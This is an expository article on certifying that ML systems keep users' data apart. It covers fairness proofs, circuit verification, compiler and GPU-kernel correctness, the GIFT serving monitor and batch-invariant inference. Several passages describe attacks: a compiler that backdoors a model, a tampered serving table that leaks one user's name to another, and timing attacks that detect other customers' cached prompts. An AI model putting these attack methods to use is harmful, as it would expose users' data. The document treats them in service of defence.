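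A small influence can still reveal a lot. If Ann can read her output to three decimal places, and Ben's number can move it anywhere within a range of 0.1, she can distinguish 101 values, enough to convey more than six bits per pass. The attack by Foerster and colleagues recovered whole texts from slight changes in the output. Confidentiality therefore requires a bound of zero, or a separate argument that Ann can't observe the differences that remain.

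### Does a decision depend on age?

The same question arises within a single request. Suppose a bank's network receives an applicant's age and the amount of credit they want. Is there any amount for which changing the age alone would change the decision?

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, call a network causally fair if the chosen input never affects its decision. This is noninterference for one input, with the decision as the only output that counts. They developed Libra, a tool that proves it for small networks with ReLUs. Once an analysis knows which ReLUs are active (pass their input through) and which give 0, the network is a simple linear formula. However, 4 ReLUs have 16 combinations of these states, and 40 have more than a trillion. Libra reduces the number it has to consider in three steps:

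1. It divides the possible inputs into boxes by everything except age, until each box has only a few ReLUs whose state is uncertain.
2. For each box, it works backwards from each decision to find the inputs that lead to it.
3. It removes age from the descriptions of those inputs. If an amount now appears under both "approve" and "deny", age can change the decision for that amount.

In one example, the network denies credit when the amount is above 10,000 and the applicant is over 60, and approves it otherwise. When the analysis leaves out age, approval is possible at any amount, but denial is possible only above 10,000. This proves that age has no effect on the decision for amounts of 10,000 or less, though it does matter above that.

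Urban and colleagues tested whether Libra could find a known bias by training networks on two versions of a German credit dataset. In one version, age made no difference. In the other, they had given bad credit ratings to some people aged 60 or over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. For loans above that amount, age could change the decision in 23.4% of the input space for the median network trained on the biased data. The median was still about 6.7% for networks trained on the data without this bias.

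The share of inputs that Libra could analyse fell as the networks grew. On networks that predict income from census data, it covered 99.9% of the input space with 20 hidden neurons, 61.4% with 80 and 24.3% with 320, within a 13-hour limit. With 1,280 neurons, it couldn't finish even half the input space in that time. But when the analysis was restricted to 0.009% of the inputs, it covered more than 99.9% of that portion at every network size.

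A developer could avoid this analysis by leaving age out of the inputs, so that there is no path to check. Urban and colleagues explain that this isn't enough for fairness, because a postcode may indicate a person's age or race. An analyst can check the postcode as the sensitive input instead, but a proof for one input doesn't cover others correlated with it.

Later tools are faster. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes bounds for two copies of a network, such as one for women and one for men. If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits the ranges of the other inputs and tries again. In one example with 30 pairs of job applicants who differ only in gender, the first split certifies the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5. A second split certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60%. FairQuant often finishes in seconds, while Fairify, an earlier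 tool that encodes the network exactly, often times out after 30 minutes. In the paper's experiments, Fairify could certify only networks of up to 100 neurons.

They also explain that ordinary robustness checkers don't help, because these try to prove that all inputs in a region get the same decision. That would be true of the whole input space only if the decision were to hire everyone or no one.

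Work from 2025 suggests that dependence on protected attributes is common in the small networks used as benchmarks. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) reports a counterexample in 15 of 17 two-copy models and a timeout on another. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examines an income network with 90 combinations of protected attributes. In the worst cases found, changing only those attributes produced 19 clearly different outputs. On average, fewer than 4 of 2,245 counterexamples were that severe, so a random sample could easily miss them.

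*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from networks that are provably fair. Fairify verified these starting networks for the entire input space. The fairness figures for the trained networks come from tests.

### Which parts of a network can be left out?

Some researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small set of parts responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually fix the outputs of all the other parts at zero or at an average, then check on sample inputs that the network still gives nearly the same answer. This check does not prove that the other parts have no influence.

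Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that shows why this doesn't follow. A toy network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six parts that each compute one bit. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0
- v₆ = 0

The equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. Checking all four inputs proves that x₁ has no influence on the output, even though four paths connect them. The part v₁ alone also reproduces the network's output, but v₂ still matters, because removing only v₂ makes the output wrong whenever x₁ = 1. Removing v₂ and v₃ together has no effect.

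Hadad and colleagues prove two more precise claims about circuits in real networks. In both, C is the circuit, f_C is the network with the other parts set to values α, and f is the original network:

- Input robustness: ‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for one fixed α and every input z in a region Z. Replacing the other parts with these fixed values changes the output by at most δ anywhere in the region.
- Patching robustness: ‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for each chosen input x and every α that the other parts can produce on inputs in Z.

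Patching robustness limits how much the parts left out can influence the output. For a chosen x, any two settings of those parts give outputs within δ of the original, and therefore within 2δ of each other. Input robustness doesn't limit this influence, because it covers only one setting of those parts. Neither claim covers inputs outside Z. In the experiments on input robustness, Z consisted of small neighbourhoods around sample images.

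To prove the claims, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one larger network, then use a standard verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. They did this for small image networks, with a neuron or a convolutional filter as the smallest part. Circuits found by testing sample inputs satisfied input robustness in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the image dataset. The certified circuits always satisfied it and were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 parts instead of 16 on one set of photographs, for example. Finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while finding one by testing took less than a second.

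"Certified" can also refer to a different property. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that the choice of parts is stable when someone edits the set of example inputs. Their method deletes examples at random, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this many times. It certifies a part as in or out only if the results agree often enough. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the required level of agreement, the decision holds for up to

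r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 5. The method works on larger models than the verifier can handle, including the language model GPT-2 Small. But a part "certified out" is one that the search would still leave out after a few edits to the examples. It may still influence the output.

### What a zero gradient leaves open

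Engineers often use gradients to look for influence. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. A zero gradient at one input value is weak evidence of independence. The gradient of max(0, z − 5) is zero at z = 1, but increasing z to 6 changes the output from 0 to 1. Rounding z to the nearest whole number has a zero gradient wherever the gradient exists, but changing z from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the result from 0 to 1. The gradient of z² is zero at z = 0, but any change from there changes the result.

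Searches guided by gradients also have this problem. Akash and colleagues note that fairness testing often works poorly where gradients are weak. A hidden trigger can create such a region, because nothing changes until the trigger is complete.

An ablation replaces the output of one part, often with zero or an average, to see whether the network's output changes. If it doesn't, the part may still matter, because another part may act as a backup. In max(u, v), where u and v always hold the same positive number, setting either one to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero changes the result. The part may also matter only for inputs that the engineer didn't try. Hadad and colleagues checked circuits that had passed an ablation test with zeros or averages, and patching robustness held for only 33% to 63% of them.

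Tests can prove that a dependence exists. If the exact gradient at an input isn't zero, some small change to that input changes the output. If ablating a part changes the output, then the output depends on that part's value, but the network might never produce the replacement value. Hadad and colleagues mention this as a common criticism of replacing values with zero.

Software for computing gradients makes a similar distinction between the structure of a program and its behaviour at one input. Knowing in advance which gradients must be zero makes it faster. CasADi, a widely used tool, finds them from the graph by taking unions of sets of inputs, much like label propagation. If it finds no connection, the gradient is zero for every input. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) describes a method that carries numerical values along with the sets. For max(0, z − 5) at z = 1, it can report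 that the result doesn't depend on z, but this holds only near that input.

A local result of this kind can become a proof for a limited region. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) studies sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that gives a weight of exactly zero to scores below a threshold. CasADi still reports a possible influence from every score, because the graph connects them all. But at a given input, the program can measure η, the smallest gap between any score and the threshold. If L is an upper limit on how fast the scores change with the inputs, the same scores keep a weight of zero as long as no input changes by more than η/(2L). With η = 0.2 and L = 1, for example, every input can change by up to 0.1.

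## Does a proof about the model graph hold for the running system?

A model graph has no memory addresses. Each operator produces a new tensor, which keeps its value for as long as a later operator needs it. A real GPU has limited memory, so software must decide where each tensor goes, reuse the space afterwards and start each kernel with the right addresses. A certificate for the graph therefore holds for the running system only if four other parts work correctly:

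- The compiler must translate the graph without connecting one user's data to another's output.
- The kernels must read and write only what their operators call for, in whatever order the GPU runs their steps.
- The memory manager must keep tensors apart while they are in use, and no kernel may read what an earlier request left behind.
- The serving software, which forms the batches, must tell each kernel where each person's data is and send each answer to the right person.

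Reusing memory brings back the anti- and output dependences that the graph had removed. Suppose `v` and `buf` are two names for the same storage:

```
buf[:] = x1
y1 = v * 2
buf[:] = x2
```

In this order, Ann receives twice her own number. If the compiler doesn't know that the names share storage, it may move the last line ahead of the second, and Ann receives twice Ben's number.

### What can go wrong in a compiler

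Compilers sometimes wrongly record which names refer to the same storage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled PyTorch models give wrong outputs without an error message. The largest of their six categories, with 21.6% of the bugs, concerned operations that overwrite a tensor in place. This kind of recording error usually caused the bugs in that category. Five existing testing tools together found only about a third of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark.

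In *XLA from the Trenches*, Google engineers Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report similar problems in the compiler for TPUs, the company's own AI chips. They describe silent errors such as wrong bounds on a block of data, races between memory transfers, and reads from memory that the program never initialised, which may still hold numbers from an earlier computation. Although the compiler already had nearly 200,000 distinct test cases, a new testing programme has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. The programme tries unusual settings on operations from real workloads and uses AI agents to search for further faults.

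These studies count wrong outputs, which don't necessarily depend on another user's request. If a compiler replaces 2x₁ with 3x₁, Ann's answer is wrong but still depends only on her own request. However, the bugs show that the assumption of a faithful compiler can fail without anybody noticing.

An attacker can also use the compiler. In the earlier example, deliberate tampering led a compiler to turn a harmless model into a malicious one. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) studies how attackers can exploit the differences between a model and its compiled version. It compares the two on 100 inputs per model and finds that compilation doesn't preserve strict equivalence.

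Every independence the certificate proves for the graph also holds for the compiled program if the two always give exactly the same outputs. If their outputs only agree to within 0.001, Ben's request may still change Ann's output by up to 0.002, and even a change that small can leak his data. So checking that a compiled model matches the original within some tolerance on sample inputs doesn't show that the certificate holds for the compiled model.

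One remedy is to check each translation instead of proving the whole compiler correct. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) does this for graphs that software has transformed, for example to run on several machines. It uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal, such as 2x and x + x. If the original output and the transformed output end up in the same group, the two graphs are equivalent. TrainVerify, an earlier tool with the same goal, uses a general-purpose solver, which takes more computation. Both tools compare only graphs, so the kernels need separate proofs.

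### Proving that a kernel is free of races

A kernel runs as thousands of threads, many of which share scratch memory. A data race occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and nothing in the program fixes the order. In the first section, Ann's and Ben's steps could safely share the variable `t` because they ran one after the other. GPU threads run in no fixed order unless the program enforces one, usually with a barrier, where threads wait for one another.

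Tests often miss races because the threads usually run in a harmless order. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) reports a missing barrier in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. The kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests, but 637 of them gave wrong outputs when the researchers delayed some of the threads.

SentryWard, their tool, covers every possible order. It works on kernels whose branches don't depend on the data, and proceeds in four stages:

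1. It follows one run of the kernel and records which operations the barriers place before which others.
2. It proves that every other run would have the same ordering.
3. It looks for pairs of accesses that may touch the same address, with at least one write and no fixed order between them. This is a dependence test for threads instead of loop iterations. It also checks that the kernel doesn't release memory that is still in use.
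4. If there are no such pairs, each read gets the same value in every run. The tool can then write the kernel's output as a formula in its inputs and try to prove that it equals a reference, usually the corresponding PyTorch code.

The last stage connects the kernel to the graph. If the two formulas are equal for all inputs and the reference keeps Ann's row separate from Ben's, then the kernel also keeps them separate.

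Wu and colleagues applied SentryWard to 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers. It verified 105, typically in about 15 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Most of the rest had branches that the tool can't handle. Developers have since confirmed and fixed faults in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM, all of which are widely used. In the vLLM kernel, one thread could overwrite scratch memory before others had read it. Not every flagged configuration has a confirmed fault. The tool also checks for wrong results in general, not specifically leaks between users.

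Each SentryWard proof covers one set of tensor shapes and treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. The proof applies to code in PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's software translates again before the GPU runs it. That translation can affect whether a kernel is correct. For example, one CUTLASS kernel lacks a necessary wait. Version 13.2 of NVIDIA's compiler adds the wait, which makes the kernel correct, but NVIDIA never promised that the compiler would do this.

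### What a kernel theorem covers

A second approach has language models write the proofs and a proof assistant check them. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, use this approach for GPU kernels. LARK first proves that a kernel has no races, then that it meets its specification S. Let σ be the contents of the GPU's memory before the kernel starts. In simplified form, the theorem is:

For every input x and every state σ that holds x in the agreed place, the kernel finishes and leaves S(x) in the agreed output area.

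The words "every σ" imply noninterference. The output is S(x) whatever the rest of memory holds, including numbers from Ben's last request, so the kernel can't pass on leftover data through its output.

But the theorem covers only the output area. A kernel could compute Ann's result correctly and also overwrite Ben's data somewhere else, and Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rule this out. Ruling it out requires proving memory safety, meaning that a kernel accesses only memory it is allowed to use. *ProofWright* (2025), another tool that combines language models with formal verifiers, proved that 74% of a set of kernels written by a language model were memory-safe and free of races. It could also prove that some element-wise kernels compute the right function, but it couldn't do this for any other kernels.

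Zhang and colleagues also tried LARK on ten kernels from public libraries, and it verified nine. In the tenth, a softmax kernel, one thread reads a number that another may be writing at the same moment. The race is harmless because the kernel then discards the number, but LARK accepts no races. The theorems apply to adapted versions of the kernels. Nine of the ten needed some change to what the code does, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

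Every LARK proof assumes that LARK's model of the GPU matches the hardware and that its formal version of the PyTorch code is right. The proof also assumes that the program launching the kernel has placed each tensor where it should be and kept the tensors apart, which is the job of the serving software.

### Correct kernels, wrong memory

While a language model writes an answer, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Servers such as vLLM divide the cache into blocks and keep a table of which blocks belong to which request. An attention kernel reads whatever blocks the table lists for a request.

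Shi and colleagues showed what happens when the table is wrong by altering the serving software so that it always supplied the first request's blocks. They then simulated two users, Alice and Bob, who greeted a chatbot at the same time and gave their names. Both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" Every kernel worked correctly, and a certificate for the model graph would still have been true, yet Bob learned Alice's name. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy attack, because a trusted component causes harm by following someone else's instructions.

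Serving software has also mixed up users by accident. In 2023, according to Shi and colleagues, a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline for a time. Software for running models on one's own computer has similar weaknesses. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports that one client of a llama.cpp server could load a conversation that another client had saved, in all 200 trials. The client had permission to use the server, but the server didn't check whose conversation it was.

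Proving all the serving software correct would be a huge task. According to Shi and colleagues, vLLM and the packages it depends on contain 3.6 million lines of code, and vLLM alone received about 7,500 changes in a year. Their system, GIFT, instead treats the serving software as untrusted.

### How GIFT tracks ownership

GIFT places a small program of about 5,600 lines of code, the monitor, between the serving software and the GPU. Only the monitor can start kernels or move data to and from the GPU.

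The serving software decides which requests to run together and where their data goes, but it doesn't need to read the text. GIFT therefore encrypts each user's tokens with that user's key. The monitor decrypts them just before they enter the GPU and encrypts the results with the owner's key before they leave. If the serving software sends Ann's answer to Ben by mistake, Ben can't read it.

The monitor must also track who owns the data inside the GPU. Recording an owner for every number and updating the records with every instruction would be slow. Earlier work that tracked data this way made GPU programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT instead keeps one record for each segment of memory that belongs to a single person, such as a row of a table or a block of the KV cache. The model's weights have a special owner, "parameter".

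For each kernel, the developers prepare an information flow graph. Its nodes are memory segments, and its arrows show which input segments can affect which output segments. For example, a kernel might add a bias (a row of weights) to each row of a table and replace negative results with zero. In its graph, the only arrows into output row i come from input row i and the bias.

The developers draw this graph by hand. They then translate the kernel into C++ and use KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, to check that the graph includes every flow in the code.

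The graph then becomes a rule that the monitor applies whenever the serving software asks to start the kernel:

1. Find the tensors at the addresses that the serving software supplied.
2. Check that their shapes are the expected ones.
3. Check that no two tensors overlap, unless the kernel is meant to use the same memory twice.
4. Check that the tensors in the role of weights really belong to "parameter".
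5. For each output segment, check that all the personal data flowing into it has the same owner, and record that owner for the output.

If any check fails, the monitor does not start the kernel. In the example with Alice and Bob, the attention kernel would combine Bob's query with Alice's keys and values, so it would fail the fifth check. The monitor also blocks kernels from reading memory that has no ownership record, and it deletes a tensor's records when the serving software releases the tensor. This prevents a new request from reading data left by an old one.

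The overlap check guards against aliasing. If the table of results overlapped the bias, the kernel would write Ann's data over weights that Ben's next step reads, and those weights would still be recorded as "parameter".

Shi and colleagues use the bias kernel to show how much work the segments save. With B rows of H numbers and seven instructions per number, ordinary tracking takes 7BH operations. GIFT checks once that the bias belongs to "parameter", reads the owner of each of the B input rows, and records an owner for each of the B output rows, so it needs only 2B + 1 operations. For 32 rows of 4,096 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of 917,504.

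So little work remains that an ordinary processor can do it while the GPU is still busy with earlier kernels. The ownership records then describe the state the GPU's memory will have when each new kernel starts. Before any data leaves the GPU, the monitor waits until the memory has reached the recorded state.

### Kernels that run at the same time

Running ahead works as long as kernels execute in the order the monitor started them, but a GPU can work through several queues, called streams, at once. Suppose an attention kernel in one stream reads Ann's part of the KV cache while a second stream overwrites it with Ben's data. In the records, the result belongs to Ann, although some of it comes from Ben's data.

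To prevent this, the monitor records which kernel last wrote each segment and which kernels last read it. If the last writer is in another stream, the monitor starts a kernel that reads the segment only after that writer has finished. Before it starts a kernel that writes to the segment, the last readers in other streams must also have finished.

These are Bernstein's three conditions, applied to whole kernels and memory segments instead of program steps and variables. The monitor enforces them only where two kernels use the same segment. In one test, this gave 12% higher throughput than a simpler rule that paused all other streams whenever a race was possible.

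Races between the threads of one kernel are a separate problem. If the C++ version of a kernel runs its threads one after another, KLEE can't find a race between them, so a proof like SentryWard's would still be useful.

### Which part of the guarantee is static?

The flow graphs describe what a kernel can do with any data, and the developers validate them before the service starts. The rest of the guarantee depends on run-time checks, because nobody can know in advance which addresses the serving software will supply or who will own the data there.

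GIFT is therefore designed to refuse any kernel that would mix two users' data, not to prove that a server will never try to run one. For example, a kernel that computes one quantisation scale for a whole batch fails the fifth check when the batch holds several people's data, because the scale has no single owner. A refusal protects both users but may leave them without an answer. A certificate for the model graph complements GIFT by showing in advance that correctly placed data won't cause such a refusal.

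A graph certificate covers both confidentiality and integrity, but Shi and colleagues leave the integrity of answers out of scope. Compromised serving software can therefore still make Ann's answer worse, as long as it doesn't reveal someone else's data.

Shi and colleagues wrote rules for 29 families of kernels, enough to run common models such as Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 on vLLM and on DistServe, another serving system. GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle at a given speed by up to 5%. A second version, GIFT-CC, also protects the data from whoever runs the machine. It uses confidential computing, in which the hardware shields memory from the operating system. GIFT-CC reduced the number of requests by up to 7% in ordinary use, and by up to 10.7% with speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Most of that reduction came from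 the protected hardware itself, since GIFT-CC was at most 2.1% slower than an ordinary server on the same hardware.

GIFT's main weakness is how much of the preparation is manual. People draw each flow graph and help translate each kernel into C++, because no tool can yet do the translation or run all CUDA code symbolically. A translation error could make KLEE miss a flow. People do this work once per kernel and repeat it only when the kernel's flows change.

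Some kernels are also closed-source. Shi and colleagues suggest deriving approximate rules for these by running the kernel on sample inputs, but acknowledge that such rules may be unsound. GIFT's guarantees also depend on NVIDIA's driver and the GPU itself working correctly. Without confidential computing, they depend on the operating system and the software that separates virtual machines as well.

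### What response times reveal

Küchler and colleagues exclude side channels, such as response times, from their graph certificates, and Shi and colleagues exclude them from GIFT. A common side channel comes from prefix caching. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a long contract, a server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. This reuse, called a cache hit, makes the second answer start sooner. If different customers share the cache, Ben can infer from a fast response that somebody else has recently sent the same contract. He must already have the text or guess it, but he may only need to know that a rival is working on the same contract.

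The time difference is easy to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues perfectly separated cached from uncached prefixes in llama.cpp with each of four models, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds.

A server can't hide a cache hit just by delaying the faster answer until its normal arrival time, because the hit also speeds up the requests behind it. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) explains that servers process requests in steps, each with a token limit, and start the next step as soon as one ends. If a hit removes 2,048 tokens of work and a step has room for 2,048, everything waiting behind that request moves forward by a whole step, including requests unrelated to the cached text. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

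An attacker can therefore send some short requests around the guess and see when they finish. Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. An attacker who is right 99% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. On a single server with realistic traffic at up to half its capacity, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

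The attack works less well in larger systems. It needs a brief moment when no one else's request arrives, and such moments are rare on a busy server. With two or four servers behind a router that sends similar requests to the same machine, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and only for texts of at least 4,096 tokens.

Sun and Xiao tested several defences that keep a shared cache:

- Delaying only the request that had the hit left the attacker with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.
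- Random delays blur the signal, but reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, about 9 to 16 times the shift they were meant to hide.
- In principle, a server could simulate a second schedule without hits between customers and release every answer at the simulated time. This hides the hits completely under strict conditions, including a single server and exact timers.

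With perfect hiding, customers get no speedup from one another's text, and only the provider saves work. Sun and Xiao prove that this is unavoidable, because any benefit a customer can notice also reveals something about other customers' text. If ε is the advantage the provider is willing to allow, a customer's gain from text written by k other accounts is at most on the order of kε.

They therefore recommend not sharing the cache between people who don't trust one another. When the server computes the label under which it stores a text, it can add a salt, a different value for each group of users, so that identical texts from different groups get different labels and never match. Commercial services already keep caches separate by account or organisation, but a reseller may serve many strangers through one account, and the provider can't separate them unless the reseller identifies them.

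GIFT's ownership rules should also prevent one user's request from using another's cached blocks, since each block has one owner. That removes this signal, but requests can still delay each other in other ways.

### When one customer's errors affect another

Many companies send requests through a gateway, a program that distributes them among several model servers. When a server fails, the gateway stops using it for a few seconds, a period called a cooldown. Sharing the cooldown among customers helps them all if the server is really down. But *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, one customer's failed requests could shut others out of working servers.

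They found two ways for this to happen. In the first, a customer exceeds their own request limit, and the gateway rejects the next request without contacting any server, but it can still record the rejection as a failure of a server that the request named. Two such rejections were enough to move another customer off both of their usual servers. In the second, a customer's permitted requests briefly use up a server's capacity, and the cooldown outlasts the shortage. In one test, the server answered direct requests 3, 6 and 9 seconds after the burst, while the gateway still refused the other customer.

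This influence can change the answer. A gateway may send the excluded customer's requests to a backup that runs a different model or is in another country. If Ben's errors move Ann to another model, her output may change, even though both model graphs keep their users separate and every kernel is correct.

Gao and colleagues propose a fix for each case. The gateway can mark rejections that come from a customer's own limit, so that they never count against a server. It can also keep a separate cooldown record for each customer when a server reports too many requests, and share only the records of other faults. With separate records, none of another customer's 60 requests went to a backup after the server had recovered, down from 54. The drawback is that when a shared limit is exhausted, each customer's cooldown starts only after the server rejects that customer's own requests, so the server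 receives more requests that it can't serve.

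## Can other requests change a result through rounding alone?

Suppose the model graph keeps Ann's and Ben's data apart, the kernels have no races, and the serving software puts everything in the right place. Ann can still receive different bits when Ben's request joins the batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds her numbers, even though his numbers don't enter her sums.

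In exact arithmetic, the order makes no difference. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, it does:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. Their exact sum is zero, but adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

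### How the batch changes the order

A GPU contains many processors, and a kernel runs fastest when all of them have work. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that runs on two processors and adds up each row of a table. If the table has four rows, each processor adds up two whole rows. If the table has only one row, the kernel splits it between the processors and then adds the two partial sums.

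Suppose Ann's row is (100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1), which adds up to 2 in exact arithmetic:

- With three other requests in the batch, one processor adds her numbers from left to right: ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.
- When Ann is alone, the kernel splits her row: (100,000,000 + 1) + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0.

The other three people's numbers make no difference, only their presence. In a real network, the discrepancies are usually tiny.

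Serving software makes many such choices. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, list several that depend on the batch:

- FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, can divide a long text's keys and values among several processors. The batch determines the number of parts.
- The same kernel works through keys and values in blocks called tiles. The batch affects the width of a tile, and a different width groups the same numbers differently.
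- For mixture-of-experts layers, the software looks up kernel settings in a table and uses the row nearest to the number of tokens in the batch.
- When several GPUs each hold part of a sum, an operation called all-reduce adds the parts. The software chooses a method according to how much data the batch sends.

The order can also depend on how the server divides Ann's own text. A server first processes the prompt ("prefill") and then writes new tokens one at a time ("decoding"). If it prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50, it groups her keys differently than if it had prefilled all 150.

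Thinking Machines points out that a language model typically produces an answer without using any GPU kernels whose threads add their results in whatever order they finish, though such kernels are a common explanation for varying answers. In the article's test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. But multiplying a single row by a matrix gave a different result from multiplying 2,048 rows at once and keeping the first row of the result. The largest difference was 1,669, in sums with individual terms as large as a million.

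The server is therefore deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests. To Ann, who sees only her own, the answers vary with the load.

### Batch invariance and position invariance

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output bits in every batch and at every position. Zhao and colleagues write Fₙ(X) for the kernel's output on a batch X of n requests. If X′ is another batch, with m requests, batch invariance means that

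xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ for all n, m, i and j.

Batch invariance is stricter than the earlier noninterference formula, which compares only batches of the same shape. The kernel that splits a lone row satisfies that formula but isn't batch-invariant.

Position invariance is weaker. The size of the batch stays fixed, and if the requests change places, their outputs must change places with them:

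Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X) for every reordering P.

A layer can satisfy this formula and still let one request affect another. The earlier layer that subtracts the batch mean satisfies it because swapping Ann's and Ben's rows just swaps their results, but changing Ben's row changes Ann's result. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume separately that no request's computation uses another request's values.

They classify the kernels in their own system as follows:

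| Kernel | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, mean, softmax | no | yes |
| Attention that splits keys and values | no | no |
| Attention without splitting | yes | yes |
| All-reduce in a ring of GPUs | no | no |
| All-reduce in a fixed tree | yes | yes |

The most time-consuming kernel, the matrix product, has only the weaker property. Engineers must therefore either write a new kernel that always adds in the same order or keep the fast kernel and control the batches it receives.

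### What a fixed order costs

Thinking Machines took the first option and published batch-invariant kernels for matrix products, attention and normalisation. According to Willison (2025), the accompanying code ran the language model Qwen3-8B deterministically under vLLM. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used serving system. vLLM has since added its own batch-invariant mode.

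A kernel with a fixed order can't adapt to the batch size. If it never splits rows, processors sit idle when the batch is small, and if it always splits rows, it does unnecessary work when the batch is large.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured at most 194 trillion operations per second for the batch-invariant matrix-product kernel, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard kernel. Part of this gap arose because the batch-invariant kernel didn't use newer hardware features, so a better kernel could narrow it.

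SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% when the server had all its requests from the start. It also slows every request in a batch, including those that don't need reproducible output. In a test with eleven requests, only one of which needed reproducible output, the server produced 415 tokens per second instead of 931.

LLM-42 avoids most of this slowdown by checking tokens after generating them. The server generates a group of tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in a pass of fixed size, where position-invariant kernels always add in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the recomputation, and continues from there. Only requests that need reproducible output are checked this way. In the test with eleven requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

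Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system controls the batches in advance. It prefills each prompt alone, and during decoding it keeps the batch at 256 entries by padding it with dummy tokens. It also turns off splitting in attention during decoding, uses a fixed tree for all-reduce, and gives each request its own random number generator. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But the padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With only one, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch exceeded 64 entries.

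Zhao and colleagues prove by induction that CoRun's output doesn't depend on other requests, provided that the kernels have the properties in the table. They also ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then together. The tokens and their probabilities matched exactly, though each answer had at most eight tokens.

### Kernel selection as a program to analyse

Many fast kernels always add a request's numbers in the same order once their settings are fixed. For these kernels, the batch can affect Ann's bits only by changing which kernel runs or with what settings. Xin and colleagues therefore apply dependence analysis to the code that makes this choice. Their system, Detent, rests on the following condition:

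kernel batch invariance and selection batch invariance together imply end-to-end batch invariance.

Kernel batch invariance means each available kernel, with its settings fixed, adds a request's numbers in an order that depends only on that request. Selection batch invariance means the choice of kernels and settings doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. If both hold, Ann's numbers go through the same operations in the same order in every batch, so her result is the same bit for bit.

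The condition also requires that Ann's output depend mathematically only on her own input, which rules out layers such as batch normalisation in training mode. Detent assumes that this requirement holds, and a certificate for the model graph could prove it.

Programmers write the selection code in a small language called SelIR, and the server runs that same code. The analysis therefore can't drift away from the program it describes, as a separate model of it could. Here is an invented example, in which `n` is the number of tokens in the batch:

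```
row   = nearest_row(n)
tile  = table[row].tile
parts = table[row].parts
if n > 500: method = "ring"
else:       method = "tree"
```

Selection points are the values that the code passes to the kernels. Here they are `tile`, `parts` and `method`. Both `tile` and `parts` depend on `n` through `row`, and `method` depends on `n` through the branch.

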